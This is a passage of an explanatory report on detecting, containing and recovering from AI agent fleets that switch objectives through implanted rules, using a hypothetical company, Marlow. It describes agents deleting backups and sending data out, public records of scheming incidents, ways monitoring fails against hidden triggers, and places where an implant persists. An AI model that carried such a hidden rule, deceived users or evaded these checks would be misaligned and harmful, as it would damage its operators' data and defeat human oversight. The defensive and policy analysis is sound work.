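Bollinger and colleagues asked whether public information could reveal an AI system operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation, and rated 12 possible traces. Two had high ratings for both feasibility and value: transcripts that users publish of an AI system behaving deceptively or ignoring instructions, and output that does far more than the task required or applies great skill to a trivial goal.

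The transcript method has had the most practical testing. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible scheming-related incidents, and the monthly number was 4.9 times as high at the end as at the start. People choose which conversations to publish, so these numbers can't measure how common such behaviour is. But if a popular consumer agent switched objectives, hundreds of similar complaints on one day could be an early public warning. Marlow's build agents have no public users, so a switch there would not produce this kind of warning.

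The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models, since an agent that depends on such a model has to contact it at every step. Bollinger and colleagues rated this method's feasibility as medium. Millions of ordinary programs contact the same companies, so a connection alone reveals very little, and an agent that has switched objectives may make no more requests than before. Seeing the traffic also requires access to a network, so the method suits network operators better than independent researchers.

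None of the 12 ratings comes from a test on a confirmed loss of control, because no confirmed case was available. One security engineer warned that years of attempts to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically had never really succeeded. Signatures of known threats had worked better, the engineer said, but a new hidden rule would not have a known signature.

### Pooling records without sharing everything

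The 50 companies could find their common address by pooling their logs, but agent logs may contain source code, customers' details and passwords. A central store of them would be a valuable target for thieves, and competitors could learn a lot from it. Companies have several ways to share less:

- **Confirmed incidents only.** This reveals the least, but a company that saw just two odd contacts would have nothing to report.
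- **Placeholders.** Software replaces names and customer numbers with neutral labels before a record leaves the company. Reid and colleagues recommend this for data passed between agents, and it would also preserve the order of an agent's actions in a log.
- **Coded addresses.** Each company turns unfamiliar addresses into codes using a shared secret key. A central counter without the key can see that 50 companies reported the same code, then ask them to investigate. Anyone who obtains the key could test guesses about where a company's agents connect.
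- **Noisy totals.** Each company adds a random number to its daily count, which hides what any one agent did but still allows an estimate for the whole group.

Noise makes detection harder. In the example of 50 companies, the combined total is about 1,000 new contacts a day, with a standard deviation of 32. If each company adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, the figure for the combined total becomes:

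$$
\sqrt{1000 + 50 \times 5^2} \approx 47
$$

An increase of 190 contacts would then be 4 standard deviations instead of 6. That is still easy to detect, but the same noise would hide many smaller changes.

The protection also weakens if a company reports every day. Over 25 days of steady activity, the noise in its average falls from 5 to 1. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem when agents negotiate, where another party can work out private information from many messages that may each look harmless. A pooling scheme therefore needs to limit how much a company reveals over months as well as in each report.

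Besides privacy, participation is an obstacle. Bollinger and colleagues propose a voluntary database of logs from self-hosted agents, but concede that a malicious operator would not contribute. One of their interviewees thought companies were very unlikely to share safety data unless regulators made them. Voluntary pooling could still help honest companies that have installed the same bad extension, since they all gain from finding it early.

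### The first hour after an alarm

An alarm may turn out to have an innocent cause, but Marlow can't wait for a full investigation while agents are deleting backups. A simple rule is to take a protective step when the probability *p* of a real attack is greater than the cost of the step, *C*, divided by the loss it would prevent, *L*:

$$
p > \frac{C}{L}
$$

Suppose a fleet that has switched objectives could do €400,000 of damage in an hour. Blocking deletions and transfers to new addresses for that hour would cost €2,000 in delayed work, so it is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. Stopping all 200 agents would cost €40,000, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 10%. These figures are invented and assume each step prevents the whole loss, but they show why a weak alarm can justify a cheap, reversible step.

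While the block is in place, staff can check whether anyone released an update that morning and whether the harness's records support the alarm. If they find no innocent explanation, Matsuoka recommends limiting what the agents can do before looking for the rule. Marlow would revoke the agents' credentials, block outside connections, make shared storage read-only, stop agents from forwarding messages or synchronising memory, and isolate the affected machines. The same limits should apply to the 90 agents that didn't switch.

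Staff should revoke credentials quickly, because an attacker who has copied one can keep using it after every agent has stopped. But if there is any sign of malware like Miasma, with its decoy token, they should deal with that first.

Before deleting anything, the staff should copy the memory, logs and settings to storage that the agents can't reach, and record digital fingerprints of the model and extensions. A poisoned note may be the only evidence of when the rule arrived.

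Marlow should also warn the skill's publisher, the model provider and other companies. A registry can withdraw a bad skill, and a provider can suspend access to a model, but no organisation can halt a problem that has spread across many platforms. Reid and colleagues compare the missing mechanism to the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges. They point out that a company ordering such a halt might have no legal protection if it interrupted other people's business.

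### Rebuilding more than the model

A new model doesn't remove a rule stored in memory, settings or extensions. Dehghantanha lists search indexes, workspaces, access tokens, memory, connections between agents and update channels among the places where a compromise can persist. With the weights and the backups, that gives Marlow a list to work through:

| Place | How to rebuild it | How the rule could return |
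|---|---|---|
| Weights and the files supplied with them | Install a version from a trusted source and check its fingerprint | The trusted version already had the rule |
| Memory, summaries and search indexes | Recreate them from notes with known, acceptable sources | An agent reads the original document again |
| Workspaces, startup files and project settings | Replace them with approved copies and review every command that runs at startup | Someone opens a project that nobody cleaned |
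| Skills, plugins and tool servers | Reinstall approved versions and turn off automatic updates | The next update brings it back |
| Credentials | Cancel them and issue new ones | Someone overlooks a copied credential |
| Other agents | Keep them disconnected until staff have rebuilt them too | A contaminated agent synchronises its memory |
| Backups | Use a copy from before the rule arrived, stored where agents can't change it | The copy is too recent |

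Staff can easily choose a backup that is too recent. If an agent saved the poisoned note in March, a backup from July will restore it, even though the fleet was behaving perfectly in July. If staff can't establish when the note arrived, Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from records of known origin instead of restoring the whole database. That takes longer, and Marlow would lose some useful lessons.

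The staff can then return permissions in stages. A rebuilt agent could first read the August incident report in a copy of the system with fake data and no outside connection. If it behaves normally over repeated runs, the report probably no longer triggers the rule. These runs don't rule out a second trigger, so the first agents put back into use should have fewer permissions than before.

### Why do limits on authority work when detection fails?

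A permission check can block a harmful action even if nobody has found the implant that caused it. Matsuoka describes the aim as protecting data without having to trust the model.

At Marlow, 48 switched agents acted without review. If their credentials had not allowed them to delete backups, and the network had allowed connections only to approved destinations, both parts of the attack would have failed even if nobody suspected an implant. The blocked requests would also have been a clear alarm, since they would have come from 48 agents on the same day. Matsuoka therefore wants security tests to record separately whether the agent recognised the attack, whether it refused, whether outside software blocked the action, and whether the system recovered. Only the last two remain dependable once the model or its memory is compromised.

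Limits on an agent's authority have gaps. A check may not cover every tool, as in the AgentWorm experiment, and it can't stop harm done with a permission the job requires. For example, a coding agent must be able to change code, so it can add a subtle flaw without breaking any rule. The limits work best against deletion, outside transfers and access to unrelated systems.

Strict limits can also stop agents from doing useful work. Agents using CaMeL, a design that prevents untrusted text from controlling their actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its security guarantee. Companies often use human approval for the difficult cases, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that people stop reading requests when they become too frequent. They also describe screens where the label "Update customer record" hides a direct change to a live database. An approval request should therefore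 show the actual command and count as refused if nobody answers it.

### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains the reporting duty, which is set out in Article 73. High-risk systems include AI built into certain regulated products and AI for certain listed uses.

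The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it came into force. The main dates are now these, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
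|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

For AI in one group of regulated products, monitoring and incident reporting requirements start two years before the main rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which these requirements, in Articles 72 and 73, began to apply to providers.

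None of these duties specifically covers a sudden change across a whole fleet. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what makes an incident serious: death or serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A fleet that wiped a power company's systems could well qualify. A hidden rule that staff found while it was still dormant probably would not, and 50 small losses at 50 companies might each be too minor to report. Marlow's coding agents probably aren't high-risk systems in the first place.

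The law firm A&O Shearman notes that providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have separate reporting duties under Article 55. These duties could apply to Marlow's model provider, though not necessarily if the rule was in Marlow's own memory. Banks and other financial companies must report major computer incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, so a bank might have to report an attack like Marlow's even if the AI Act did not require it.

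Companies and regulators are still working out how far the EU AI Act's requirements extend. OpenAI submitted a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil-society groups have urged the EU to build the capacity to check the answers, because the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers report about themselves.
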